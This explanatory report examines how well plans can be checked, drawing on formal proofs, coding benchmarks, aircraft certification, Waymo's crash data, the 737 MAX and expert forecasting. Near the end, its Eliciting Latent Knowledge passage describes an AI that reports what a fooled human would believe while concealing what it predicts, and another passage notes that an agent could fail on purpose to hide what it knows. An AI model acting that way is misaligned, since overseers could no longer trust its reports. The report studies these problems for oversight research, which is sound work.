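Fetzer was right about the logic, and Klein and colleagues also write that verification can never be absolute. CompCert's missing limit is an example of the problem he described, since the proof was about a processor slightly different from the real one. But only studies like those of Csmith and the distributed systems can show how often such mismatches occur, and they found that the proved parts were much more reliable than ordinary code.

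### Code that passes its tests

Most software is never proved correct, so people check it by running tests and reading the code. AI companies have also used tests to measure how well their models write code. The popular benchmark SWE-bench Verified has 500 real problems from open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The model receives a description of the problem and the code from before the fix. It passes if its change, or patch, makes a set of hidden tests succeed.

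In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on this benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of its older models had not consistently solved. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% had serious flaws. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that didn't matter. One required a function named "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so correct patches that used another name failed. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description.

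The share of flawed problems is probably lower in the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that its model found hard. But the flawed problems in the audit alone make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems, well above the 5–10% that the research organisation Epoch AI had estimated. Experts had reviewed each problem three times before the benchmark came out. OpenAI also found that all the leading models it tested could recall some of the problems or solutions from their training.

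OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew that advice too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Some reject correct patches, while others test so little that an incomplete fix can pass.

Open-source maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, may reject a patch even if it passes good tests. In experiments by the evaluation organisation METR, mentioned in *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The maintainers were inconsistent, accepting only 68% of the human-written patches that their projects had in fact adopted. Even with an adjustment for this, they would have rejected about half of the AI-written patches that passed the tests. Some rejections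 were about style, but others were for patches that broke other code or didn't solve the problem. The models dated from 2024 and 2025 and had no chance to revise their work.

Lu and colleagues, at the coding company Cognition, built their benchmark around the maintainers' standard. In one task, the model had to write a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but printed the other lines directly. The output was exactly right, but if someone later changed the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line would move. No test of the program's current behaviour could catch this fault, because it would appear only after such a change.

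Maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, including time trying to cheat their own criteria and writing valid solutions that the criteria might wrongly reject. This is worthwhile when many models attempt the same task, but not for checking a single small patch. The second version, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), has larger tasks and stricter criteria. A patch scores zero if it has any fault that would stop a maintainer from accepting it. In October 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. In November Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2.

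### When AI writes the tests and the proofs

AI could make good tests easier to produce, but writing a test is a different skill from judging an answer. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, asked language models to do both for the same programming problems. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.74 and 0.90 at judging whether a given program was correct. But the sets of tests they wrote accepted only 19–42% of the correct programs, because the models invented requirements that the problems never stated. Most of the models were small or medium-sized and answered without reasoning first. Letting stronger models reason helped in some cases but not in others.

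One remedy was to discard any set of tests that rejected a program known to be correct. This cut wrongful rejections from 58–92% to about 5% or less, but only 5–39% of the sets remained. Chen and colleagues also planted errors in lists of acceptable answers and asked models to review them. The models noticed a wrong entry six to seven times as often as a missing one. Omissions in a specification are likewise hard to catch in review because there is no wrong statement for the reader to notice.

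Proofs suit AI better because a machine can reject every bad one. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc and colleagues gave language models formal specifications and asked for programs with machine-checked proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of the problems in Dafny, a language designed for verification, but on only 27% in Lean. Those results are more than a year old, and the Lean proof of VP ≠ VNP that OpenAI released in November 2026 is more than twice as long as the seL4 proof, though it proves a mathematical theorem rather than the correctness of a working program.

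If AI can also write long proofs about software, it could save most of the 20 person-years of proof work. People would then mainly need to check the specification, which for seL4 is 4,900 lines, and the assumptions about the hardware, which no proof about the code can confirm.

### Confirming a flaw, fixing it and showing that none remain

Christiano argued that a security hole may be hard to find but is easy to confirm once someone points to it. Experience with Csmith mostly supports this. Anyone can confirm that a compiler crashes by running it. But compiler developers ignore a report of a mistranslation if the evidence is a huge random program, and Yang and colleagues think they are right to. Someone first has to cut the program down to a few lines whose correct result is obvious, so confirming is easy partly because the person who found the bug has already done this work.

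In 2026 AI began to find flaws on a much larger scale. The technology site Clubic reported that more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities had been recorded that year by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. These numbers fit Christiano's expectation that AI systems could search for flaws and leave people to confirm them, though they don't measure how long each flaw took to confirm.

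Fixing flaws has been slower. In November, Infosecurity Magazine described VulnCheck's critical review of Anthropic's public list of flaws found by its AI. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, so about 4% were marked as fixed. Someone who repairs a flaw has to understand the code around it and avoid breaking anything that depends on it, which is closer to writing software than to checking it. A council might have the same trouble if an AI critic found fifty real faults in its water plan, since each could take an engineer weeks to fix.

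A long list of confirmed flaws does not show that few are left. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 in October 2026 alone, more than in any earlier full year, and many of them had presumably survived years of testing and use. A search can also stop finding flaws while many remain. After the fuzzer Csmith had almost stopped finding bugs in two leading compilers, other methods found large numbers of them. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020) explain that a fuzzer stops finding bugs because its biases keep it away from parts of the compiler. Showing that a program has no flaw of a certain kind requires defining exactly what counts as a flaw, then covering every case by model checking or proof.

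## Certifying engineering designs by analysis, simulation and test

Engineers who certify an aircraft have to account for wings that bend, crack and corrode, whereas a proof about code assumes the hardware works. Their work lies between checking a program and checking a city's water plan. A wing acts on the physical world, as the water plan does, but metal and air follow well-known laws, and engineers have recorded gusts, hard landings and broken parts for about a century. Regulators regularly approve wings they could not have designed, and airliners' wings almost never break in flight.

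### One wing from requirement to service

Certifying a wing starts with its limit load, which Flight International defines as the maximum load an aircraft should experience during its service life. US rules for large aircraft multiply this by a safety factor of 1.5, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Factor of safety*, and engineers call the result ultimate load. SKYbrary's *Ultimate Load* gives the same factor for Europe and adds that the structure must normally hold ultimate load for at least three seconds without failing.

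| Stage | What happens to the wing | A mistake it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Regulators list the gusts, manoeuvres and landings it must survive, and set the margin | A designer who assumes calm weather |
| Analysis | Engineers calculate the force on each part | A part that is too thin |
| Simulation | A program divides the wing into small pieces and calculates how they bend together | A corner where stress builds up |
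| Component tests | Engineers break samples of metal, joints and panels | An alloy weaker than its data sheet |
| Full-scale load test | Jacks bend a complete wing | Parts that affect each other in unexpected ways |
| Certification | The regulator compares the evidence with each requirement | A requirement nobody tested |
| Monitoring in service | Airlines inspect the wing and report damage | Cracks that take years to grow |

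The Airbus A380, the world's largest airliner, went through all of these. In an early trial in Toulouse, Airbus bent the wings to limit load, held one loading for about 45 minutes and tested whether the control surfaces still worked. In February 2006 engineers increased the load until a wing broke. AVweb's *Is The A380 Ready For Prime Time?* reports that it broke between the engine mounts at 145% of limit load, with the tip bent by more than 24 feet (7.3 metres). The target was 150%, so the wing was 3.3% too weak. HeraldNet's *A380 wing tests* reports that Airbus's head of engineering put the break between 145% and 150%.

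The prediction was wrong, but the wing still carried about 45% more than the highest load expected in service. The margin is meant to absorb errors of this size and differences between wings. The break also showed engineers where to add metal. Airbus officials conceded that "some slight improvements" might be necessary, according to AIN's *Airbus thinks it has overcome A380 structural test failure* (2006). The co-chief executive of Airbus's parent company told Flight International that there would be no second test.

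Airbus added about 30 kilograms of reinforcement, and regulators certified the aircraft that December without a second test. The evidence that the stronger wing would reach 150% was a calculation corrected with measurements from the weaker wing.

In 2010 an engine on a Qantas A380 blew apart in flight, and engineers repairing the plane found small cracks in brackets inside the wing. European regulators ordered inspections in January 2012 and a month later extended them to all 68 A380s in service. Airbus traced the cracks to the choice of alloy and to stresses from assembly. A test that bends a new wing once until it breaks can't reveal damage that builds up over hundreds of flights. Inspectors did find the cracks before any wing failed.

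### Solving the equations and choosing them

A simulation of a wing can be wrong because the program solves its equations badly or because it uses the wrong equations. Engineers call checking for the first error "verification" and checking for the second "validation". This meaning of "verification" is narrower than the one used elsewhere in this report.

Verification is mostly mathematics. Suppose a program predicts that a wingtip will rise 7.0 metres, then 7.3 metres when engineers halve the size of the pieces, and 7.375 metres when they halve it again. The second change, 0.075 metres, is a quarter of the first, 0.3 metres. If the method's error should fall to a quarter with each halving, the program is working correctly, and its answers are converging on 7.4 metres.

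But the equations may be wrong even if 7.4 metres solves them correctly. Simple equations for bending assume that the wing hardly moves, whereas a tip that rises by seven metres changes how the air pushes on the wing. Dividing the wing into smaller pieces would not reveal this mistake, because the program would only get closer to the wrong answer. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Strength and deformation* (2010) requires engineers to account for such changes when they are significant. It also requires them to check their load calculations against measurements in flight unless they can show that their method is reliable.

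Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz argued in *Science* in 1994 that nobody can verify a model of a natural system. They used "verify" to mean showing that a model is true, which they thought possible only in a closed system such as logic, where everything that matters is known. Natural systems are open, so a model of water moving through rock, for example, needs values for the rock between boreholes, where nobody has measured it.

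A good match with observations doesn't solve this problem. Two different models can fit the same measurements, and errors within a model can cancel out. To illustrate the mistake of treating a match as proof, Oreskes and her colleagues described someone who promises to stay at home if it rains. Finding that person at home does not prove that it rained. They concluded that observations can confirm a model to some degree but never prove it true, and that models are most useful for testing ideas and exploring what might happen. They worried that officials would call a model "validated" to reassure the public, for instance about a nuclear waste store.

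Modellers replied that they had never claimed to establish truth. In a 1998 textbook on verification and validation, the engineer Patrick Roache objected that the critics had used a philosophical definition instead of the technical one engineers use. In engineering, a validated model is accurate enough for a stated purpose, within a stated error and range of conditions. A wing model that is off by 3% can be good enough for designing wings with a 50% margin.

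The reply is convincing for the A380, because engineers could test the aircraft under the loads they had modelled. It is weaker for a river in 2045, because nobody can test the river under that year's climate, and a model that reproduces thirty years of flow well may still fail after farmers upstream drill new wells. The modellers' definition also allows an official to call such a model validated without stating the conditions it was validated for, which is what Oreskes and her colleagues feared.

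### Failures too rare to wait for

Engineers can break a wing in an afternoon because they can load it far beyond anything it will meet in service. They can't expose a rare fault in flight-control software this way. By convention, a failure that could destroy an airliner should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. At that rate, a single unit running day and night would take over 114,000 years on average to fail once. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher, engineers would need about three times as long without a failure, by the rule of three.

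Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, used an even stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. The average wait is then more than 1.1 million years for one unit and about 114,000 years for ten. They also examined ways to shorten the wait:

- Programmers can fix each bug they find and extrapolate the improvement. In one program, the share of inputs that caused a failure fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.
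- Separate teams can write three versions of a program and let them vote. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But Knight and Leveson had tested 27 separately written versions on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict.
- Testers can run slow systems faster than real time. If software makes one decision a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the average wait falls to about 16 months. Flight software makes at least ten decisions a second, so this doesn't help much. Someone also has to work out whether each answer was right, which can take longer than producing it.

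It is especially hard to confirm that versions fail independently. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two versions fail together once in ten million hours. Testers who ran the system for a hundred years would probably never see two fail together. They might then assume the failures are independent and conclude that the system is hundreds of times safer than it is.

Regulators approve flight software mainly by examining how people specified, wrote and tested it, because nobody can measure whether it meets the failure rate they want. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise found that only relatively modest levels of reliability can be justified scientifically.

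### How many miles prove a car safe

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) did a similar calculation for driverless cars. Human driving in the United States resulted in 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles in 2013.

| What the miles have to show, with 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for injuries |
|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than that of human drivers, if there are no failures at all | 275 million | 3.9 million |
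| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| A rate 20% lower than that of human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million |

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. They called for simulations, small trials and rules that change as evidence comes in.

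A message on a mailing list for safety engineers, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, objected that the calculation ignores everything about a car except its mileage. Nobody would put a driverless car on the road without taking many precautions first, so it is better to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence people already have. This is fair, but that earlier confidence needs its own evidence.

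Ten years later, the driverless taxi company Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, about the shortest distance in the table for deaths. Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Their rate of crashes with serious injuries or deaths was 95% lower than that of human drivers.

This doesn't contradict Kalra and Paddock. They asked what a company could show before it opened to the public, whereas Waymo collected its miles by running a taxi service. The distance for injuries in the last row also assumes an improvement of only 20%, and an improvement of 82% would show up within about 10 million miles. Waymo's total is close to the 275 million miles given for deaths, but that distance is enough only if no deaths occur. Waymo reports that it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically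 significant result on fatal crashes.

The figures come from the company, although it publishes the data so that others can repeat the analysis. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety covered about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. It found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police than human drivers did, but a higher rate of them in Austin, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026).

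Waymo's crash record is strong evidence that its cars have injured far fewer people on city streets than human drivers would have, but weaker evidence about the next version of the software. Bryan Reimer of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made the latter point in Sataua (2026), *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, on the grounds that many of the miles came from earlier versions. Waymo's comparison combines all versions because splitting the miles by version would leave too few for each. Before releasing a new version, the company decides in a separate review whether it is safe enough, and it later uses the crash record to check how well such reviews work.

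The comparison also leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven too little to produce useful statistics. On November 5, 2026, three of its cars entered a closed construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame, California. Separately, a Waymo car in San Francisco tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On November 11 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides everywhere, which affected five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

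After similar incidents in May, Waymo had paused freeway rides, made corrections and gradually resumed the rides from late July, but the fault came back. Waymo also issued two recalls in November, one over closed freeway lanes and one over cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. The recalls covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). A fault in shared software affects the whole fleet, unlike one human driver's misreading of a closure sign.

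Waymo says these incidents caused no injuries or collisions, so they would not have changed its injury figures. A car can break an important rule many times before it affects the crash statistics. The incidents don't show that Waymo's cars are worse than human drivers on freeways, because nobody has compared the rates. They do show that good results on city streets did not establish that the cars could handle a closed freeway, and that a company's announcement of a fix is not enough evidence that it works. The department will lift the ban only when Waymo demonstrates that its cars can detect and respond to such hazards.

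### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a sensor gave a false reading, and software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines, mounted further forward, tended to push the nose up in certain manoeuvres. The first version acted only at high speed and only when two kinds of sensor agreed, and it could move the horizontal part of the tail by about 0.6 degrees. After test flights in 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time. The new version relied on one sensor, which measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

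The regulator did not properly review this version. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), a panel from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), NASA and nine other aviation authorities, found that Boeing had not updated important certification documents after the change. The FAA knew that MCAS existed, but separate groups had received only fragments of information about it, so it was hard for anyone to see what the whole system could do.

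Boeing also wrongly assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct an unwanted activation of MCAS, so it rated this hazard in normal flight as "major", two levels below catastrophic. A catastrophic rating would have ruled out relying on a single sensor. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report, Boeing tested pilots' reactions in a simulator by making MCAS move the tail, but did not simulate the faulty sensor that would cause this. In the accidents, the faulty sensor also set off a shaking control column and warnings about speed and altitude. Crews had to find the cause amid these alarms, and the crew in the first accident had not heard of MCAS because Boeing had left it out of their manuals.

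Years earlier, one of Boeing's own pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator test and judged the result catastrophic, according to the final report of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020). Boeing continued to assume that pilots would respond within about four seconds.

Feeding a false sensor reading into a simulator and watching several ordinary crews deal with everything that followed would have been much less work than designing an airliner. That didn't help, because nobody responsible for approval insisted on this check. The wing engineers had to compare their prediction with reality in a standard test, whereas existing guidance allowed Boeing to rely on an assumption about how pilots would react.

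After the first crash, the FAA told airlines to remind crews of an existing emergency procedure. In December 2018 it estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The MAX kept flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash came three months later. The FAA grounded the aircraft on March 13, 2019, after many other countries had already done so. It let the MAX return in November 2020 with new pilot training and software that compares two sensors and no longer pushes the nose down repeatedly.

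### Why engineering checks usually work

Engineering checks work best when conditions are standard. Every large airliner has to withstand much the same gusts and landings, so engineers can reuse their methods and compare a new wing with hundreds of older ones. They had no such history for MCAS, the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX. If the design changes during review, the checker may have approved something other than the final design, so every argument that relied on the old version needs checking again.

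Safety margins let a checker approve a design without predicting its behaviour exactly. The A380's wing could break at a lower load than planned and still be far stronger than it needed to be in flight. MCAS had no comparable margin, because one bad sensor could activate it, and safety then depended on how quickly the pilots reacted.

Many standard tests exist because something once failed. Two de Havilland Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in flight in 1954. Investigators put another Comet in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered its cabin pressure until the metal tore, after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights. Manufacturers now test new airliners for metal fatigue in a similar way. Investigators could find the cause because they had the wreckage and an identical aircraft to test, and the industry had to act on their findings.

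A regulator can also limit the damage from a mistaken approval by suspending use of the design in time. California took Waymo off the freeways before anyone was hurt, whereas the FAA waited until a second airliner had crashed. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes broader data reporting, which makes it easier to see when to act.

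A city can copy some of this for its water supply. It can build more treatment capacity than it expects to need, study what went wrong in other cities, and keep the old reservoir connected so it can switch back. But its pipes, soil and residents are not standard, and a safety margin only helps when a problem the designers anticipated turns out to be larger than expected. Extra pumps, for example, help in a dry August but don't stop river water from dissolving lead.

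## Judging whether the plan's world model is right

A safety margin can't cover a danger nobody anticipated, so someone has to judge the planner's world model itself. If judging it takes a world model as good as the planner's, people who couldn't have written a plan can't check it either. Yudkowsky made this argument about plans from a very capable AI.

### What a capable planner has to know

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent that can reach a wide range of goals must contain an accurate model of its surroundings, even if nobody built one into it. A planner could in principle do well without a world model by following habits that happen to work, but habits are not enough for an agent with that range of goals.

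The theorem applies to a simple world with a finite number of states. The agent always sees which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. The probability that a given action leads from one state to another never changes. A goal is a list of things to achieve in order, or a choice between several such lists, and its depth $n$ is the length of the longest list. The agent's failure rate $\delta$ measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent, so an agent with $\delta = 0.2$ reaches every goal up to depth $n$ with at least 80% of the best achievable probability.

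Anyone who can set goals for this agent and watch what it does can estimate the probability $P$ that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The error is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The method offers the agent bets. Suppose a robot can press a button that sometimes opens a hatch. It must press the button 100 times and get either at most 30 openings or more than 30, and its first move shows which outcome it is aiming for. A perfect agent aims for the more likely outcome. The questioner repeats the task with other numbers in place of 30. If the robot switches its aim between 49 and 50, the hatch must open about half the time.

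If the goal depth is 101 and the agent always does as well as possible, the error bound for a probability of 0.5 is about 0.07, so the estimate must lie between 0.43 and 0.57. For a probability of 0.001, the bound is about 0.0045, so the estimate could be zero or more than five times the true value.

For nearly perfect agents, Richens and colleagues also give a sharper result, in which the error shrinks roughly as $1/n$. At this depth the error is about 0.01, which is much better for the even chance but doesn't help with the rare event. If the hatch opens once in a thousand presses, it will probably not open at all in a hundred, so a perfect robot always bets on the fewest openings. It would bet the same way at any probability below about 0.7%, including zero.

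A capable planner may therefore know little about rare events that a checker cares about. An accident with a one-in-a-thousand chance each day happens about once every three years, which is often enough to matter to a city. The theorem shows only that the planner could reach its goals without knowing much about such accidents, not that it is ignorant of them.

Ordinary failures make less difference. If the agent is only half as likely as the best one to reach its goals, the bound for the even chance rises from 0.07 to 0.10. But Richens and colleagues prove in a second theorem that an agent that only has to get the next step right needs no world model. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the main result to agents that act partly at random and to worlds they can't fully see. Acting at random makes the estimates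 worse, but the agent still has to learn how its world works. Both versions assume fixed probabilities, but the probabilities in a city change.

### What a checker has to know

The theorem covers only agents that reach goals, but its proof suggests that a perfect checker of all plans would need a world model about as good as a perfect planner's. Someone who could always tell which of two plans was more likely to succeed would get all the bets about the hatch right, and anyone could work out the same probabilities from those verdicts.

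A councillor only has to check one plan. In the sand-castle example, the plan "erect, erect, erect" works 57.8% of the time. To confirm that figure, a checker has to know that an unprotected attempt succeeds one time in four, but doesn't need to know anything about digging. The odds of digging a moat matter only to someone who wants to confirm that no other plan is better. More generally, Zhu (2026) explains in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that a model only has to capture what is relevant to its purpose.

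The checker can also question the planner's reasons. If the planner says treated river water won't corrode the pipes, the checker can ask for the laboratory tests and have a chemist read them. That takes much less knowledge than designing the treatment.

However, a checker has to know something about the world just to tell which parts of it a plan affects. A checker may confirm every item on the planner's list of pumps and permits and still miss the lead. So checking a single plan takes less detailed knowledge than planning, but may require broader knowledge. A city could get some of that breadth by asking a plumber, a doctor and a chemist what the plan would change in their fields before showing them the planner's list.

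### What the planner knows but doesn't report

Questioning the planner works only if the answers reflect what it knows. In their 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu imagined a vault that holds a diamond. An AI runs the vault's doors and traps, and people watch the diamond through a camera. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the people see nothing wrong. The AI may have foreseen the theft, because it had to model the thief to predict what the camera would show, but the people have no reliable way to get that information from it.

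Training the AI to answer questions, and rewarding the answers that people know are right, would not ensure that it answers honestly. A system that answers from its own model of the world would do as well in this training as one that answers with what a person watching the camera would believe. Their answers differ only when the person is fooled, and then the person can't tell which answer to reward. Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered many ways of favouring the honest system, and for each they found a case in which the method could fail.

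An AI that plans water supplies could have the same fault. If engineers graded its answers during training, it might report that the river is safe because engineers reading the same data would think so, even though it predicts that the water will contain dissolved lead.

Richens and colleagues see their theorem as a possible way around this, because it recovers a world model from an agent's choices rather than its answers. The recovered model also gets more accurate as the agent gets more capable. But the questioner has to describe a state, such as "diamond gone, picture in place", before setting a goal about it, so the method won't reveal a danger that nobody has imagined. The method also depends on the agent trying to achieve its goals. In a made-up world with 20 states and five actions, it worked well even with agents that completely failed at some goals, but those agents had no reason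 to hide anything. An agent that failed on purpose could conceal the probabilities that the method is meant to recover.

### Scoring 43 research ideas before and after the work

Researchers can also measure how well people judge untried plans. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had researchers carry out 43 ideas that experts had already scored as written proposals. The ideas were mostly new ways of instructing language models, on seven topics such as coding, bias and factual accuracy. Human experts wrote 19 of them, and an AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, wrote the other 24.

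Each of the 43 researchers named topics they knew and was randomly assigned an idea on one of those topics. They had three months, spent 103 hours on average, and wrote a short paper on the results. They could change details such as the data they used, but not the method. Then 58 experts reviewed the papers and code, with four or five reviewing each project. Neither these reviewers nor the earlier ones knew whether a person or an AI had written each idea.

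| Average score, from 1 to 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

On paper, the AI's ideas scored higher than the human ones on all four measures. After the work they scored lower on all four.

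Reviewers' scores mostly failed to predict which ideas would work, which is what someone approving a particular plan needs to know. The correlation between expected and actual effectiveness was 0.02 for human ideas and 0.17 for AI ideas, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none. For the overall score, the correlations were 0.16 and −0.09 respectively. Average scores for human ideas hardly changed, apart from the overall score, but that doesn't show that reviewers had judged individual ideas well. AI ideas that were rated more exciting on paper tended to be rated less exciting afterwards, with a correlation of −0.32.

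These correlations are very uncertain. To be distinguishable from chance, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.4 with 24 ideas, or about 0.46 with 19, and none of these is. The true correlation for the effectiveness of AI ideas could be zero or as high as 0.5. The later scores are also opinions, though better informed, and disagreement among reviewers lowers any correlation.

The finding that human ideas scored higher is also uncertain. When Si and colleagues counted all 181 reviews separately, human ideas scored significantly higher on excitement, effectiveness and overall. But reviews of the same project aren't independent, and when the researchers counted each idea once, none of the differences was significant. With that method, the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures.

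The reviewers' comments help explain the fall. Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that a method would succeed, and one wrote that an idea would be exciting if the experiments showed significant improvements. Afterwards, reviewers could see the results, and they also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements, some of which a careful reader might have found in the proposal. One AI idea required a dataset that didn't exist. In six others, researchers replaced the planned human ratings with automatic ones to save money, but leaving out those six didn't change the conclusions.

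A review of a finished project took less than an hour, about 1% of the time it took to carry out the idea, but there were already results to check. This fits Leike's doubt about how much easier checking is when the checker gets no feedback from the real world.

### Experts predicting experiments

Experts have done better at forecasting some other experiments. DellaVigna and Pope (2018), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, asked academics how hard people would work at a simple task under 15 different incentives. The average of their forecasts was close to the results and more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. An expert's academic rank, field and number of citations did not predict their accuracy. Experts did better than non-experts overall, but no better at ranking the 15 incentives, which is the kind of judgment someone choosing between plans has to make.

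In a much larger experiment, Katy Milkman and colleagues tested ways of getting people to exercise. *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (2021) reports that 45% of the four-week programmes significantly increased weekly gym visits, by 9% to 27%. The best one gave people a tiny reward for coming back after a missed workout. Only 8% of the programmes had a measurable effect after they ended. According to *Megastudies*, a later review, 30 scientists had designed 54 programmes for 61,293 participants. Impartial judges failed to predict which programmes would work best.

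One possible reason for the difference is that paying people more has a large and familiar effect, while many of the gym programmes were similar nudges whose effects differed by a few percentage points. A city may have an easier task than the gym judges when it chooses between a river and a reservoir, but a harder one when it chooses between five ways of persuading residents to save water.

*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed 53,298 forecasts for 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. Forecasters expected larger effects than the experiments found, but the average forecast was a good guide to which effects were large. Academics forecast slightly better than others, although expertise in the particular field didn't help. People who were more confident in their forecasts were less accurate. So a council would do better to average several independent forecasts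 than to follow its most confident adviser, and it can expect a smaller benefit than that average suggests.

Experts may still know which questions nobody can answer in advance. In *SciPredict* (2026), experts predicted the outcomes of experiments in the natural sciences and rated whether each outcome was predictable without doing the experiment. They were right about 80% of the time when they considered the outcome predictable and about 5% of the time when they didn't. The AI models in the test couldn't make this distinction. The experts' success doesn't necessarily conflict with DellaVigna and Vivalt's result, because asking whether anyone could predict an outcome without trying it may produce a more useful answer than asking experts how sure they are.

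### AI systems predicting experiments and events

Newer AI systems are better than chance at predicting laboratory results, but far from reliable. *Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents descriptions of real experiments in chemistry, biology, medicine and materials science and asked them to rank the outcomes. In one task, the agent had to rank 13 versions of a reaction, identical except for one additive, by how much product they yielded. Agents had eight hours and could run simulations and search the web, though the rules forbade looking up the answers.

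The best agent's rankings had an average correlation of 0.478 with the measured results on the 100 public tasks. Tu and colleagues had chosen those tasks partly for their difficulty and left out simple trends. On another 16 tasks from unpublished experiments, which they had not selected in this way, 12 of the 13 agents did significantly better than random. GPT-6 Astra scored no better at its highest effort setting than at its medium one, though it took nearly five times as long.

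The agents agreed with one another (average correlation 0.52) more than with reality (0.33). They also tended to calculate quantities that were easy to compute but didn't determine the outcome. So if a council asks five AI systems about a plan and they all give the same answer, it may have little more evidence than if it had asked one.

Records of similar experiments improve predictions much more than longer reasoning does. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 predict how various changes would affect the performance of AI models. Across five research settings, its predictions had an average correlation with the measured results of 0.51 when it had only a description of the change, and 0.77 when it also had results of earlier experiments in the same setting. In one setting, more reasoning raised the correlation only from 0.61 to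 0.65, while adding the records raised it to 0.89. Among 13 language models, the weakest with records predicted better than the strongest without them. So a lack of information limited these predictions more than a lack of computation did.

Records from elsewhere also helped on average, but they can mislead. In one setting, the standard recipe already included a training method that had improved performance in other settings. A simple statistical method based on those results predicted that a variant of the training method would help, but the variant made performance worse. Claude Opus 5 predicted the result almost exactly from the description alone. Similarly, a water treatment that worked in other cities might help less than expected in a city that already uses something like it.

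AI systems do better still when they can see results as they go. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), AI models and human experts designed experiments for eight AI research tasks, and a separate AI system ran each experiment and reported back. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the scores of the best human attempts with less than half the computing time. That estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37 times the experts' efficiency. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose tasks with quick feedback, whereas someone planning a water supply makes most of the choices before any feedback arrives.

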